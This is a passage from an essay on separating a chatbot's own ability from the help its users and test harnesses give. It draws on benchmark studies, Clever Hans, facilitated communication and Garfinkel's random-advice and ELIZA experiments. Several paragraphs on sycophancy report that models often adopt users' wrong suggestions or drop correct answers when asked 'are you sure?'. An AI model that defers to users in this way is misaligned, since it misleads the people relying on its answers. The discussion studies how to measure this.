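Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, re-analysed the answer-first data, leaving out vague replies and keeping only the cases in which the model recommended a definite option. GPT-4o alone was right in 88.4 per cent of these cases and people with GPT-4o in 85.1 per cent, a much smaller gap than in most of the table. That fits the view that users lose more correct answers while questioning the model than while choosing an answer. When GPT-4o contradicted a user's first answer, the user followed it about 70 per cent of the time.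 A simulated rule that weighed the user's stated confidence against the model's record on the question selected GPT-4o's answer in 92 per cent of disagreements and raised the joint score to 87.7 per cent.

With Llama, the scores for the model alone (78.7 per cent) and people with the model (79.5 per cent) did not differ significantly, and the simulated rule did 1.4 points worse than the real users. Kong and colleagues suggest that the real users did better than the rule because they could read Llama's explanations and judge its reasoning, while the rule used only two numbers. If so, these users provided a check on Llama's reasoning that the stronger model mostly did not need.

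GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8b both date from 2024, and Kong and colleagues, writing in November 2026, still relied on the same conversations, so the effects may well differ in size for current models. One recent comparison, with only three human participants, points the other way. *SlackBench* (2026) tests AI agents, which are models that carry out series of actions with software tools, on tasks about collaborative software projects. Three researchers attempted the same tasks and could use AI tools such as Claude Code. They averaged 84.5 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 77.0 to 92.0), well above most of the agents working alone. *SlackBench* labels this result human performance, but it is a joint score because the researchers could use AI. Dividing the credit would also require a score for the same people without AI.

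### A program in the user's place

Conversations with paid participants are expensive, so Chang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o to play the user, training it further on the real conversations about 237 of the questions. It then had to start conversations about the other 159 questions, decide when it had enough information, and submit an answer.

The joint scores from these simulated conversations correlated with the real ones at 0.63 when the chatbot was GPT-4o and 0.65 when it was Llama. Before the simulator's extra training, the correlations were 0.41 and 0.39, lower than the 0.49 and 0.61 between the free-text model-alone scores and the real joint scores on the same questions. Without that training, the simulator made too few human mistakes, so it produced far more perfect scores than real people did.

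For Llama, even the trained simulator improved only slightly on the plain baseline, from 0.61 to 0.65, though the average error also fell from 20 points to 17. An evaluator who uses a language model as the user without training it to simulate one therefore learns how the chatbot performs for an unusually competent user. Other researchers use simulated users to control what the user knows, which doesn't require reproducing ordinary people's mistakes.

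### A hundred earlier experiments

ChatBench covers one kind of task, but *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 106 earlier experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023. They yielded 370 comparisons, each with a score for people alone, for the AI system alone and for the two together.

The differences here are given as Hedges' g, which divides the difference between two averages by the standard deviation so that results on different scales can be combined. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever scored higher alone, the people or the AI system (g = −0.23, 95 per cent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The second comparison slightly disadvantages people with AI, because the higher of two imprecise scores tends to be inflated by luck.

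The average matters less for the person's share than whether the person or the AI system was better alone. Adding a person lowered the result where the system was better (g = −0.54), but the combination beat both where people were better (g = 0.46). One set of experiments used the same interface and the same pool of participants for several tasks, with an AI system that was right 73 per cent of the time in each. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55 per cent and the combination 69, four points below the system alone. In classifying pictures of birds, people alone scored 81 per cent and the combination 90. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the machine.

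GPT-4o's mathematics results in ChatBench fit this pattern. Llama's results on moral scenarios don't, since people alone did much better than the model and still gained nothing from using it. The results of the 106 experiments also vary far more than chance would explain, and most come from tasks in which people chose among fixed options after seeing a machine's suggestion. When people created something, such as a text or an image, the combination did slightly better than either alone (g = 0.19), but the difference was not statistically significant. The meta-analysis also leaves out tasks that neither party can do alone, where the person's share could be largest. One example is the two-step puzzle, for which the user's and the model's contributions each came to 1.

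Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, argue that these experiments gave people little chance to learn when they could rely on the machine. They reviewed all 74 papers in the meta-analysis and found that only ten included conditions where participants learned the correct answer after each case. With this feedback, people and machines together did about as well as or slightly better than the better of the two alone (g = 0.12), and without it they did somewhat worse (g = −0.17). Neither estimate was clearly different from zero.

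The contrast was sharper when the AI system also explained its suggestions. With feedback, g was 0.30, although the interval still included zero, and without feedback it was −0.31. Perhaps explanations mostly make suggestions more persuasive until people learn how often such explanations are wrong. None of the experiments varied feedback alone, so Berger and colleagues treat their result as tentative and call for experiments that do. If the result holds up, users who get feedback will contribute more to the joint score because they get better at selection.

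### Scores of current models

Many of today's hardest tests involve no conversation. A company or an evaluator feeds in the problems and a program checks the answers. One such test is FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems whose hardest level is Tier 4. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of a model released in September 2026, reports a score of 98 per cent on that tier. If OpenAI's own figure is accurate, the kind of mirror Sejnowski described cannot explain it, because there was no interviewer whose intelligence the model could have reflected.

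Proof-checking software such as Lean also removes human judgement from scoring mathematical arguments. Someone writes the theorem in a formal language, the model produces a proof in that language, and the software accepts the proof only if every step follows from the rules. A reader can't improve such a proof by interpreting it generously. People still have to check that the formal statement matches the theorem they meant, because the software will also accept a correct proof of the wrong theorem.

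ARC-AGI-3 tests something closer to learning. It consists of simple turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. The score depends on how many actions the model needs compared with people. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that GPT-6 Astra's best result was 99.9 per cent. In one run, the model completed 96 per cent of levels in fewer actions than the median person who completed them. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, says it does not regard this as proof of general intelligence, because the games are narrow and follow fixed rules.

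Rankings of newer models show that leaderboards do not always list model-alone scores. In November 2026, PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had overtaken Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines the results of several benchmarks. But Arena, a website where people vote on anonymous replies, ranked Gemini 4 Carbon first with 1527 points and Claude Fable 5.2 eighth with 1502 for the last full week of November, according to IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026).

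On the usual Elo scale, a 25-point lead means winning about 54 per cent of direct comparisons. The two lists test different abilities, which may fully explain the reversal. But Arena's voters also write the prompts and judge the replies, so each model's score depends partly on what they ask and how they interpret the replies.

### Help that people give in advance

A model tested without a user still depends on the people who prepared the test. In ChatBench's model-alone condition, the model received a complete question written by an examiner and four answer options, one of them correct. Earlier reviewers had checked the question set for errors, and Chang and colleagues removed more faulty items. The options help a model that can calculate, because a result that isn't among them must be wrong. When GPT-4o alone outscored the people using it, the comparison was therefore between GPT-4o given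 a carefully written question and GPT-4o given whatever the user typed. MMLU had also been public for years, and a model that was trained on its questions may do better with the exact wording than with a paraphrase.

In everyday use, writing the question can take most of the effort. An examiner turning the bakery owner's problem into a test item would have to include what the owner remembered about the school and the parents. Almost any current chatbot would then identify the cause. If the examiner instead gave the model only what the owner typed, the model would have no information about the school. Both scores are model-alone baselines, and the difference between them measures how much the description of the problem contributes.

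The other contribution comes from the *harness*, the software, instructions and tools that people build around a model before a test. ARC-AGI-3 shows this effect unusually clearly, because ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every developer's models and lets the model carry forward notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that the developer designed for its own model, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condense a long history instead of losing it. GPT-6 Astra's best score was 62.7 per cent in the Standard harness and 99.9 per cent in the Provider Adapter.

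Those two scores came from different settings for how much the model reasons before it acts. At the highest setting, it scored 62.7 per cent in the Standard harness and 98.6 in the other. With reasoning switched off, it scored 35.2 and 96.7, so it did far better in the second harness without reasoning than in the Standard harness with the most reasoning. News reports then compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9 per cent with 7.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that the 7.8 came from the Standard harness, and admitted that TNW's coverage had made the same mistake. In that harness, Astra scored 62.7 per cent and Sol 7.8.

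OpenAI had found the effect in July, when its researchers studied records of play to understand why GPT-5.6 Sol did so badly. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness of the time deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again at each move. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When the researchers kept the reasoning and summarised the oldest messages instead of dropping them, the score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own runs with GPT-6 Astra show a gain of the same kind.

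To tell whether this help was elicitation or supplied part of the answer, we can apply the earlier test of giving the same help to a weaker solver. GPT-5.6 Sol with retained reasoning and summaries still reached only 38.3 per cent, so the two features evidently don't contain the solutions. The comparison is rough, since OpenAI used the public games and ARC Prize scored GPT-6 Astra on a set that it does not publish. The people who set the human baseline could also remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier, so a harness that deletes the model's reasoning gives it a handicap that none of them had.

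The developers finish the harness before the scored run and apply it to every game, so it can't single out wrong answers as the teacher's "are you sure?" did. It could still contain solutions if the developers had adjusted it on the games they later used for scoring, so unpublished games are the better test.

More elaborate harnesses make the boundary harder to draw. ARC Prize also ran GPT-6 Astra in one called PRO-LONG, which let the model write and run its own code. For a maze game with guards, the model wrote one program to find routes, another for the combat rules and a third to predict the guards' patrols. The model wrote these tools itself, but people chose to give it a place to run them, and the human players had no code interpreter or scratch pad. ARC Prize therefore treats the PRO-LONG results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, and reports the Standard and Provider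 Adapter scores under separate labels.

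## Limiting what the user knows and says

Testing a model without a user removes the user's hints, but it also removes the user's questions, explanations and persistence. An evaluator who wants to measure the hints can keep the conversation and limit what the user knows or may type. Psychologists took this approach with the horse Clever Hans, and later with a method of assisted typing that seemed to let people who could not speak write fluently. In both cases the answers came from a helper who believed they came from the horse or the person being assisted.

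### The horse and the keyboard

In 1904 Wilhelm von Osten was exhibiting his horse Hans, who answered questions by tapping a hoof and seemed able to read, add and name the weekday of a given date. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst, in *Clever Hans* (1911), describes the tests that explained the performance. In one test, Hans was shown a card and had to tap the number on it. Sometimes the questioner knew the number, and sometimes nobody present did. When von Osten was the questioner and only Hans had seen the card, Hans tapped 14 for an 8. Once von Osten knew the number, Hans tapped 8.

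To test addition, Pfungst had von Osten whisper one number in the horse's ear and whispered another himself, so neither man knew the sum. In a spelling test, Hans had to tap out the positions of letters in a table. Pfungst took care to know the positions of only two letters, *a* and *s*, and Hans got only those two right.

Pfungst eventually saw that Hans began to tap when the questioner leaned forward slightly after asking a question, and stopped when the questioner involuntarily jerked his head upwards at the right number. Hans was right in 89 per cent of the 56 trials in which he could see the questioner, but in only 2 of the 35 in which large blinders blocked his view. The questioner could help just by reacting when the tapping reached the right number, without ever conveying the number itself. A chatbot user who stops asking as soon as a reply looks right gives much the same help.

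In facilitated communication, a facilitator supports the hand or arm of a disabled client, who points to letters on a keyboard. Wheeler, Jacobson and colleagues (1993), in *An Experimental Assessment of Facilitated Communication*, tested nine facilitators with the 12 clients who typed best in an institution's autism programme. Clients had to type the names of familiar objects shown in pictures. They typed without help, with a facilitator who could not see the picture, or with a facilitator who saw a separate picture that was sometimes the same as the client's and sometimes different. When the pictures differed, the only correct names the clients typed were for the facilitators' pictures.

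*Do Critics of FC “Presume Lack of Competence”?*, an article on a website critical of facilitated communication, reports that judges unfamiliar with the method scored 180 trials and found no clearly correct answer about the client's picture. That count presumably excludes trials in which the client and facilitator saw the same picture, since *Authorship in Facilitated Communication* (Saloviita, Leppänen and Ojalammi, 2014) reports that pairs could succeed on those.

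Saloviita and colleagues also give fuller counts from their own study of 11 Finnish schoolchildren. For 72 answers in a reading test, the child and the facilitator had seen different words. The facilitator's word appeared in 35 of these answers, and the child's word, in whole or in part, in two. In another test, the facilitator received a true but incomplete hint, such as "sleeps" when the child's picture showed a sleeping rabbit. The typed answers included "girl sleeps at home" and "girl sleeps in the bed and it is night", but none mentioned a rabbit.

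The results of the two investigations look alike:

| Test | Correct when the helper knew the answer | Correct when the helper did not |
|---|---|---|
| Hans reading numbers | 98% of 42 | 8% of 49 |
| Hans finding a written word | 100% of 14 | 0% of 12 |
| Hans adding two numbers | 94% of 31 | 10% of 31 |
| Facilitated typing (Saloviita and colleagues) | 81% of 100 | 2% of 190 |

People are bad at keeping what they know out of their answers, even when told to. Wegner, Fuller and Sparrow (2003), in *Clever Hands*, asked 64 students to answer yes-or-no questions at random. The students got 82 per cent of the easy ones right (such as whether a triangle has three sides), against 54 per cent of the hard ones. They were only partly aware of this, and estimated their overall accuracy at 70 per cent when it was 74. An evaluator who wants an uninformed user therefore has to find one, rather than tell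 an informed helper to withhold their knowledge.

A user can influence a chatbot's replies only through the messages and files they send. An evaluator can record these, edit them and send them again, so steering is much easier to investigate in a chatbot than in a horse like Clever Hans, which responded to movements of its questioner's head.

### Users who do not know the answer

To apply Pfungst's comparison to a chatbot, an evaluator randomly divides participants into two groups and gives both the same questions. The informed group also gets the answers and short solutions. Both groups send the same number of messages, and the evaluator scores the model's last answer, so that nobody can raise the score by stopping when the model happens to be right. The difference between the two groups' scores estimates the user's contribution.

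Pfungst's records show that a condition can seem uninformed when someone present knows the answer. Hans named the weekday correctly for 4 of 14 dates, but his keeper was standing by and happened to know those four. A participant with a search engine open in another window creates a similar problem. In tests with smaller blinders, Pfungst often couldn't tell whether Hans had seen the questioner. Hans was right in 24 per cent of the 25 trials in which he certainly hadn't seen the questioner, and in 72 per cent of the 39 doubtful trials. Counting the doubtful trials as unseen would have put his success rate without cues at about 53 per cent. Participants who may have known or looked up an answer should likewise form a separate category.

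A questioner's expectations can also affect the answers. Von Osten believed that Hans heard his questions even when he asked them silently. When he thought he had blocked the sound, 19 of 20 answers were wrong, and when he thought the sound could get through, all 28 were right. Pfungst repeated the tests and got correct answers with the sound supposedly blocked. Participants in a chatbot study shouldn't know what result the evaluator expects, and preferably shouldn't know that there is another group.

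A harder problem is that uninformed users ask worse questions. Someone who knows that solving the boat problem involves subtracting the speed of the current will mention that the boat is travelling against it. Someone who doesn't know this may leave it out, and the model will then fail because the question is missing a necessary fact. The score therefore falls both because the user gives fewer hints and because the questions are less clear.

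*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) shows how much a model's performance can fall when the user gives it all the same information but spreads it over several messages. The researchers took 600 complete instructions from existing benchmarks, for six tasks that included writing Python functions, querying databases and solving school mathematics problems, and split each one into fragments. One problem asks how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the first message asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight. Later messages add the rate, the target and the melting, with at most one fragment per message. The researchers tested 15 models on the split instructions, the originals, and a single list of all the fragments, running each version ten times.

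When instructions were split across several messages, the models scored on average 39 per cent lower, in relative terms, than on the originals. When the fragments came as a list in one message, the models kept 95.1 per cent of their original performance, so the splitting had lost little information. GPT-4.1, for example, solved 91.7 per cent of the mathematics problems in their original form, 89.7 per cent from the list and 70.7 per cent when the facts arrived over several messages. In a smaller experiment with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, splitting an instruction into two messages was enough to lower performance.

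The models' best scores fell much less than their average ones. For each instruction, Laban and colleagues calculated the 90th percentile of a model's scores, which fell by 16 per cent on average. The gap between the 90th and the 10th percentile more than doubled. The best of ten conversations with a split instruction would therefore hardly show the problem, but a single conversation might lead a tester to conclude that the model couldn't do the task.

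According to Laban and colleagues, the models tended to guess at missing details, propose a full solution too early and then keep relying on it after new facts arrived. When GPT-4o received all the fragments again in a final message, its average on four of the tasks rose from 59.1 to 76.6 per cent, still well below the 93.0 per cent it reached with the original instructions. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* that the root cause is instead a gap between what the user means and what the model takes the user to mean. Under either explanation, a model could fail at a task in conversation even though it has the ability to do it.

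All 15 models date from May 2025 or earlier. The stronger ones, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, lost about as much in relative terms as most of the weaker ones. Two models that reason at length before answering, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better. In February 2026, Liu and colleagues reported a method that reduces the loss in a range of models, so the effect had evidently not disappeared by then. The size of the effect in models from late 2026 is an open question.

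An evaluator can separate the effect of lost hints from that of lost clarity by giving half the informed users and half the uninformed users a complete written question to paste as their first message, while the rest write their own. Suppose that informed users score 80 per cent and uninformed users 50 with their own questions, but 84 and 74 with the pasted one. The difference shrinks from 30 points to 10, and the remaining 10 estimate the effect of hints in later messages. The other 20 come from the first message and may reflect hints as well as clarity, so the evaluator has to read the informed users' opening questions to check for hints.

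Help from an uninformed person can also hide an ability. One of the Finnish children could write his name with a pen, but when he typed it with a facilitator whose eyes were closed, the result was "gåujy". So a low score with uninformed users is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability, unless the model also scores low without a user.

A high score also doesn't rule out every kind of cue, because keeping the user ignorant removes the user's cues but leaves any that the examiner accidentally wrote into the question. Voudouris and colleagues use the term "Clever Hans moments" for cases in which the cue is in the material, as when an image-recognition system relies on textures and fails on pictures altered in ways that people can't see.

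### Different facts for user and model

Wheeler and colleagues showed the facilitator and the client different pictures, so they could also trace where a wrong answer had come from. This is an advantage over a plain comparison of informed and uninformed users. Researchers can test a chatbot the same way by giving the user and the model different versions of a fact that the answer depends on.

Suppose the task is to find what a courier charges for a parcel weighing 7 kilograms. The evaluator puts a price list in the model's instructions: £4 covers the first 3 kilograms, and each further kilogram costs £2. The user sees a list that is identical except that each further kilogram costs £3. The user also gets a worked solution with a mistake in it, which charges for all 7 kilograms instead of the 4 above the allowance. The evaluator asks the user to work out the price with the chatbot and doesn't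 mention that the lists differ. There are four answers to look for:

| Final answer | Calculation | Price per kilogram | Number of kilograms charged |
|---|---|---|---|
| £12 | 4 + 2 × 4 | From the model's list | Correct |
| £16 | 4 + 3 × 4 | From the user's list | Correct |
| £18 | 4 + 2 × 7 | From the model's list | The user's mistake |
| £25 | 4 + 3 × 7 | From the user's list | The user's mistake |

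If the answer is £12, the model used neither the user's price nor the user's faulty step. If it is £16, the model accepted the user's price but handled the allowance correctly despite the worked solution. An answer of £18 suggests that the model used its own price but adopted the user's reasoning, which an observer could easily miss because the £2 figure looks like independent work. If the answer is £25, the model repeated the user's solution. The strong form of the proposal predicts £25 whenever the user passes that solution on.

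The evaluator also needs to know how often the model makes the same mistake unprompted. Suppose 100 conversations end with £12 in 45 cases, £16 in 20, £18 in 15, £25 in 15 and something else in 5. The faulty step leads to £18 or £25, so it appears in 30 conversations. If the model answers £18 in 5 of 100 attempts when working alone from its own list, the user probably caused about 25 of those 30 cases. Some pairs should get matching lists and a correct solution to check that they can do the task at all, just as some of Wheeler and colleagues' pairs saw the same picture. Swapping the two lists in half of the conversations controls for one price seeming more plausible than the other.

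Following the user's price may be reasonable, since a real customer might have a newer list. The most useful reply would point out that the two lists differ. The evaluator should record such replies separately, because they can't identify them from the final price. A model that rejects the planted step might still have needed the user to supply the right one.

The sleeping-rabbit test could also be run without false information. The tester gives the user a true hint that covers part of the answer, and credits the model only for correct details that the hint did not contain. If the user knows only that the courier has some kind of weight allowance, and the answer is the correct price of £12, the other details needed to reach it must have come from the model's side.

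### Suggestions and empty prompts

A little arithmetic shows how much a model's deference to its user can change its score. Let *a* be the model's accuracy alone and *q* the accuracy of the user, who always states an opinion. Let *f* be the probability that the model adopts the user's opinion, and assume for simplicity that this doesn't depend on who is right. The accuracy of the final answer is then

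(1 − f)a + fq

Suppose a model is right 60 per cent of the time alone and adopts half of its users' opinions (*f* = 0.5). It will be right 75 per cent of the time with an expert who is right 90 per cent of the time, but only 45 per cent of the time with a beginner who is right 30 per cent of the time. The user's opinion makes no difference when *f* = 0 and entirely determines the score when *f* = 1, in which case the model is a mirror in Sejnowski's sense.

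Real models probably adopt correct suggestions more often than incorrect ones, so an evaluator has to measure the two rates separately by having users suggest right and wrong answers in a random order. In the sycophancy research that Stone and Stojnić review, models appear to adopt wrong suggestions at a substantial rate. But *f* is not always close to 1, since the models in Tsui's experiment could correct errors planted in the user's message. No user in that experiment defended the error, though. Repeating a mistaken correction three times puts a different kind of pressure on the model, so evaluators should measure the rate for that case too.

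To see what a model does without suggestions, the evaluator can replace every user message after the first with one that has no content, such as "go on" or "are you sure?". If the model still reaches the result, it didn't need the content of the replaced messages. But the evaluator has to send the replacement after every reply, right or wrong, or its timing will become a cue to whether the reply was right.

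Suppose a model's first answer is right with probability *a*, and that asking "are you sure?" once turns a wrong answer into a right one with probability *c* and a right answer into a wrong one with probability *d*. Final accuracy is a + (1 − a)c − ad if the user questions every answer, and a + (1 − a)c if the user questions only the wrong ones. The difference, *ad*, is the value of the user's timing, because it is the share of all answers that were right and would have become wrong if questioned. If *a* is 60 per cent, *c* is 25 per cent and *d* is 20 per cent, questioning every answer lowers accuracy to 58 per cent, while questioning only the wrong ones raises it to 70 per cent. Huang and colleagues' results with GPT-3.5 follow the same pattern.

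Even a message that adds no information carries some suggestion. "Are you sure?" implies doubt and may lead the model to abandon a correct answer. "Go on" implies that the answer is unfinished, so the model may add errors to a complete solution. Testing both messages, along with a version in which the user sends nothing after the first message, shows how much the wording matters. If the score falls, the original messages may have contained necessary facts. The tester should put those facts in the first message before attributing the drop to missing hints.

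### Scripts and replayed messages

A fixed script goes further and settles every user message in advance. Each model gets the same words in the same order, so no user can react to a promising reply or help a favourite. But a script can't answer reasonable questions, which puts models that ask for clarification at a disadvantage. A model that asks whether the boat is going upstream will get the next line of the script.

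Evaluators can also resend the user's messages from a real conversation, to the same model or another one, which is a good way to examine a single impressive transcript. Suppose the user's fourth message seems to contain a decisive hint. The evaluator restores the conversation up to that point and generates 50 continuations with the hint and 50 with "go on" in its place. If the model solves the problem in 45 of the first set and 20 of the second, the hint raised its success rate from 40 to 90 per cent. This measures the hint's average effect. It can't show whether the model needed the hint in the original conversation, since it solves the problem 40 per cent of the time without it. Replacing an unremarkable message in the same way is a useful control, because any change to a conversation may alter the result a little.

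Replaying a whole conversation is riskier, because the user's messages may no longer fit after the model's first new reply. Suppose the original model added the current in the boat problem and answered 30, and the user wrote, "No, you should have subtracted it." In the replay, the model subtracts correctly and answers 18, then receives a correction for a mistake it didn't make. It may point this out, or it may apologise and change a correct answer. A low score would then reflect the mismatch, while a model that repeated the original mistake would get a correction that fits.

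One solution is to stop the replay at the first user message that responds to something the new model didn't write. This keeps the conversation coherent but may leave only a message or two. Another is to keep the original model's replies in the history and generate only the next one, as in the test of the fourth message. The new model then has to continue from answers that are presented as its own but that it didn't write. Errors in those answers can hold it back, since the models tested by Tsui and by Laban and colleagues were poor at abandoning errors that appeared to be their own. A low score is therefore weak evidence of how the new model would have handled the conversation from the start.

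### Simulated users

Unlike a script, a program that plays the user can respond to what the model writes. It can also run thousands of conversations with exactly the knowledge its designers give it. For a test of steering, the simulator can be less lifelike than ChatBench's, but it must not reveal information the test is meant to withhold.

In Laban and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o-mini simulated the user. It had the whole instruction from the beginning, chose which fragment to release next to fit the conversation, and rephrased it without changing its content. GPT-4o-mini was also one of the 15 models tested, and it solved 88.1 per cent of the mathematics problems when it saw them in full, so the simulated user could have worked out most of the answers it was supposed to help another model find. It wasn't instructed to do so, and when the researchers read several hundred conversations,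 they found errors by the simulator or the other automatic components in fewer than 5 per cent. But a helpful choice of fragment, or a phrase such as "remember that some of them melt", wouldn't necessarily look like an error.

The rule for ending a conversation also helped the model. The program checked each answer the model proposed and stopped as soon as one was correct. On tasks with right and wrong answers, this gave the model several chances in a split conversation, compared with one when it received the complete instruction, and kept it from replacing a correct answer with a wrong one. The models still did much worse in the split conversations, so the reported drop is smaller than it would have been without the rule. If a study found that simulated users improved a model's score, the same rule could account for the whole improvement.

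A simulator leaks less information when it is given less. A program can release the fragments in a fixed order and show the simulator only the next one, so it can't reveal later ones early. This makes the conversations less natural, because the simulator can't answer questions about fragments it hasn't been shown.

To look for remaining leaks, the evaluator can give a weaker model only the user's messages from the transcripts and, separately, the original fragments as a list. If the weaker model solves more problems from the messages than from the list, the messages contain help that the fragments did not. If the scores are equal, the simulator may still have helped through timing, which a bare list of messages doesn't show. The same check works on transcripts from human users, who leak more freely than programs and don't keep a record of what they knew.

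## Replacing the model's replies with empty ones

The bakery owner gave the chatbot no hint about the school before she credited it with a diagnosis. Checking her messages for hints would therefore have missed her main contribution, which was how she read the reply. To measure this kind of semantic completion, an evaluator keeps the user and the setting but removes the content from the replies. If users still report that an empty partner understood their problem, they must have supplied the understanding themselves. The sociologist Harold Garfinkel began running experiments like this in 1946, nearly twenty years before ELIZA, using yes-or-no answers unrelated to the questions.

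### Random advice

The fullest account of these experiments is Garfinkel's *Common Sense Knowledge of Social Structures* (2019), which he wrote for a sociology congress in 1959. He told ten undergraduates that the Department of Psychiatry was exploring alternatives to psychotherapy for giving people advice. Each student described a serious personal problem to a supposed trainee counsellor, then asked at least ten yes-or-no questions. The counsellor listened from the next room and answered over an intercom after a standard pause. Before asking the next question, the student unplugged the connection and recorded comments on the answer. Garfinkel had fixed the order of the answers beforehand with a table of random numbers.

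He printed two of the transcripts. One student was Jewish and had been dating a non-Jewish girl for two months, and his father seemed unhappy about it. The other was struggling with physics and wondered whether to switch to mathematics. Both students received the same first nine answers: no, yes, yes, yes, no, no, yes, no, no. The second answer, yes, meant that the first student should talk to his father and that the second could get his degree. The fifth, no, meant that the first student shouldn't tell his girlfriend about the trouble at home and that the second couldn't study successfully at home.

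Both students received contradictory answers. The first was told to stop dating the girl, and two answers later to go on dating her even if his father agreed only reluctantly. He was surprised, and suggested that the counsellor didn't know what his father was like. His ninth question was whether he and his future wife should tell their children about their religious difference or let them believe that their parents had always shared a religion. The answer was no. The student said he agreed, because the children "should be told". He had applied the no to the second half of his question, but a yes would have fitted the first half just as well. Afterwards he described the counsellor as "completely aware of the situation at hand".

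The physics student asked whether he should come to school every night to study, and the counsellor's whole answer was "no." The student's recorded comment was, "He says I shouldn't come to school and study." Garfinkel reports that students very often credited the adviser with thoughts from their own questions. The same student first heard that he could improve his study habits and get his degree, and later that he could do neither. He concluded that it was foolish to keep trying for a degree.

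Across the ten sessions, students made the answers fit in several ways. Some reinterpreted their earlier question, while others waited for later answers to clarify a puzzling one. When two answers conflicted, they supposed that the adviser had learned more in the meantime, had changed his mind, or didn't know enough about the problem. These explanations are intention attributions, and they kept the semantic completion going. Garfinkel called the process the *documentary method of interpretation*, a term from the sociologist Karl Mannheim. A person treats each remark as evidence of an underlying pattern, here the adviser's view of the problem, and then uses that pattern to interpret the remarks. If an answer contradicts the pattern, the person may revise the pattern instead of giving it up.

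When Garfinkel revealed the deception, the students were surprised at how much of the advice had come from them. But he had no comparison group that talked to a real counsellor, and he presented the experiment as a deliberately exaggerated demonstration of the documentary method. It shows that people can supply nearly all the content of a counselling session, but not how much they would supply if the counsellor were giving real advice. The students also had good reason to look for sense in the answers, since Garfinkel had promised them that the counsellor would do his best.

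People resolve contradictions in different ways. *Machine Down* (Eisenmann, Mlynář and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier experiment in which Garfinkel played people a recording of a rude candidate for medical school, then told them that an expert considered him one of the best. Some listeners revised their opinion of the candidate to match the expert's. Others struggled with the mismatch and questioned both their own judgement and the expert's. An evaluator who replaces a model's replies with empty ones should expect similar differences between users, and needs enough users to average over them.

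### One half of an exchange

Garfinkel could inspect everything ELIZA contributed to a conversation. A separate script specified which keywords the program looked for, how it ranked them, and how it built a reply around each one. If the user mentioned a mother or father, ELIZA might ask about the family. If it found no keyword, it could fall back on a phrase such as "Please go on". In a 1966 grant proposal, Garfinkel pointed out that the analyst can read these rules while the user cannot. So if a user finds an insight in a reply and the rules don't contain it, it must have come from somewhere else.

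Eisenmann and colleagues reconstructed Harold Garfinkel's work with ELIZA from recordings and printouts in his archive. At Harvard in March 1968, Garfinkel told some of Weizenbaum's collaborators that ELIZA furnishes "one half" of an exchange. He compared it to a violinist, saying that nobody can understand what it is doing until the other violinist plays. Whether "Tell me more about your family" is a perceptive question or an evasion depends on what the user said before and does next, rather than on the script alone.

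In early 1969 Garfinkel and his student William Korn experimented at the University of California, Los Angeles, with LYRIC, a program that Leonard and Gloria Silvern had developed to teach physics and mathematics. They seem to have been trying to make it fail. In one run, Garfinkel typed "Uh", "Well" and long rows of dots, and explained that he was thinking about what to say. The run ended with the message "MACHINE DOWN". A human listener would have waited for him to finish. The breakdown showed that ordinary users help the program, without noticing, by sending complete messages that it can process. In another run, Korn answered LYRIC's questions with the words of a Beatles song until it output a message that it had to return control to its supervisor.

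Korn also wrote scripts that resemble a modern empty partner. One, GABBER, replied "Your what?" when the user typed "my". Two others, PERM01 and PERM02, added randomness to the choice of reply, as Garfinkel had done with the yes-or-no answers. Garfinkel and Korn also used ELIZA's evasive phrases as input to their own scripts, so no person in the conversation was making sense of what either side said.

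The archive holds only 15 runs with LYRIC, and the work probably stopped because the grant proposal failed. In the runs that Eisenmann and colleagues describe, Garfinkel and Korn did the typing, and they knew how the program worked. The runs show some of what a program needs from its users, but they don't measure how much an unsuspecting user provides.

### Delusion or ordinary conversation

Weizenbaum meant ELIZA to show how superficial conversation between people and machines was, so he was surprised that its users felt understood. Even office workers who knew it was a program wanted time alone with it. He wrote that brief contact with a simple program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". If he was right, the remedy is to explain to users how the program works.

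Garfinkel thought that ELIZA's users were doing what people do in every conversation. Each person assumes that the other is competent and following the same rules until something shows otherwise, and Garfinkel called these assumptions *trust conditions*. People let an unclear remark pass because they expect later remarks to clarify it. They can't read each other's minds, so they have to work out meaning turn by turn even when both speakers are human. On this view, the meaning a user finds in a conversation with ELIZA is a real product of the exchange rather than a delusion.

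These two accounts predict different behavior from users who know how the program works. If people complete ELIZA's replies because they believe something false about the program, they should stop once they lose that belief. If they do it out of conversational habit, they should continue even while denying that the program understands anything. The office workers' behavior fits Garfinkel's account better, although wanting privacy with a program doesn't prove that they found its replies insightful. An experiment could test this by telling half the users of an empty partner exactly how it produces its replies.

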